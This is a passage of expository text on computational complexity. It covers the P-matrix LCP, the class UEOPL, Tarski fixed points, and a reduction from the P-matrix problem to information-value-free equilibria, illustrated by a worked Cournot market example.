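The P-matrix problem is in PPAD because of Lemke's paths, but these paths are simpler than those in a general PPAD problem. A P-matrix problem has one solution for each value of z₀, so the solutions form a single path along which z₀ falls.

Fearnley, Gordon, Mehta and Savani defined the class UEOPL ("unique end of potential line") for problems like this. The input consists of circuits that compute the successor and predecessor of any node, as in PPAD, and a circuit that gives each node a number, its potential, which should increase along the path. The task is to find the end of the path from a given start, or a proof that the input is invalid, such as two nodes whose potentials show that there must be a second path.

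For an LCP, the potential is −z₀. A second path would share some value of z₀ with the first, giving two solutions for the same vector q + z₀d. M reverses the sign of the difference between these solutions, which proves that M is not a P-matrix.

UEOPL lies inside both PPAD and PLS, the class for local search. If the P-matrix problem, which is in UEOPL, were PPAD-complete, PPAD would equal UEOPL. UEOPL seems to contain hard problems, since several cryptographic assumptions imply that it is hard on average. But that evidence concerns the hardest problems in the class, and the P-matrix problem may not be one of them.

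*TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (Fleming, Göös and colleagues, 2026) gives every algorithm access to a completely random function, an idealised version of the hash functions in cryptography, and asks whether problems built from it are hard. PPAD and its intersection with PLS are both hard in this setting. For UEOPL, polynomially many queries to the function are enough to find a solution, although the computation between queries may take very long. A hard UEOPL problem, including a hard P-matrix problem, would therefore need some source of computational difficulty besides randomness.

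A second result of November 2026 starts from the hardness of UEOPL. Raising v never lowers the result of value iteration, so the values of a game are a fixed point of a monotone function. By Tarski's theorem, every monotone function on a finite grid has a fixed point, and several kinds of games reduce to finding one. Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026) encode UEOPL problems in monotone functions in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*. Under their strongest assumptions, finding a Tarski fixed point takes quasipolynomial time. OpenAI's ChatGPT 6-Astra found the first version of the reduction, and the researchers simplified and extended it.

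The result implies nothing about how hard stochastic games are, because they reduce to Tarski fixed points and not the other way round. It does mean that a polynomial algorithm for them probably has to use more than monotonicity, such as the fact that the function is a contraction or the explicit list of actions.

### A reduction from the P-matrix problem

To show that another problem is at least as hard as the P-matrix problem, we need to reduce the P-matrix problem to it. Anagnostides and Zheng (2026) found such a reduction in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Complexity of Information-Value-Free Equilibria*. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and tells each player what to do, and no player could do better by committing in advance to one fixed action. The equilibrium is information-value-free if each player does exactly as well as they would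 with their best fixed action, so the mediator's advice gives them no advantage. The idea comes from proposals to regulate pricing algorithms.

The reduction gives each coordinate i to a player who chooses whether i belongs to S. Player i gains by joining S if w_i is negative and by leaving it if z_i is negative, so individual improvements follow the edges of the cube. The sizes of the gains are what make the reduction work for random combinations. For each S, let δ(S) be the principal minor for S, and multiply the vectors z and w computed from S by it. The results are determinants, and they satisfy

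δw = M(δz) + δq.

Every term of this equation is linear, so it still holds after averaging over any distribution of S. The payoffs make player i's gain from always leaving proportional to minus the average of δz_i, and the gain from always joining proportional to minus the average of δw_i. In equilibrium neither gain is positive, so both averages are nonnegative. Because the advice is worth nothing, the larger gain is zero, so at least one average is zero. Dividing the averages by the average of δ, which is positive because M is a P-matrix, gives the solution of the LCP.

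Take the Cournot market with M = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and q = (−9, −6):

| S | δ | δz | δw |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | (0, 0) | (−9, −6) |
| {1} | 2 | (9, 0) | (0, −3) |
| {2} | 2 | (0, 6) | (−12, 0) |
| {1, 2} | 3 | (12, 3) | (0, 0) |

Any distribution that gives weight to one of the first three sets makes an average of δw negative. So both players always join, and dividing (12, 3) by 3 gives the outputs (4, 1).

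A polynomial-time algorithm that computes these equilibria to high precision would therefore solve every P-matrix problem, and hence every simple stochastic game, in polynomial time. Standard learning algorithms find an equilibrium with error ε in time polynomial in 1/ε, which is fast when low precision is enough. But recovering the exact solution of the LCP requires an ε with polynomially many digits, which makes 1/ε exponentially large.
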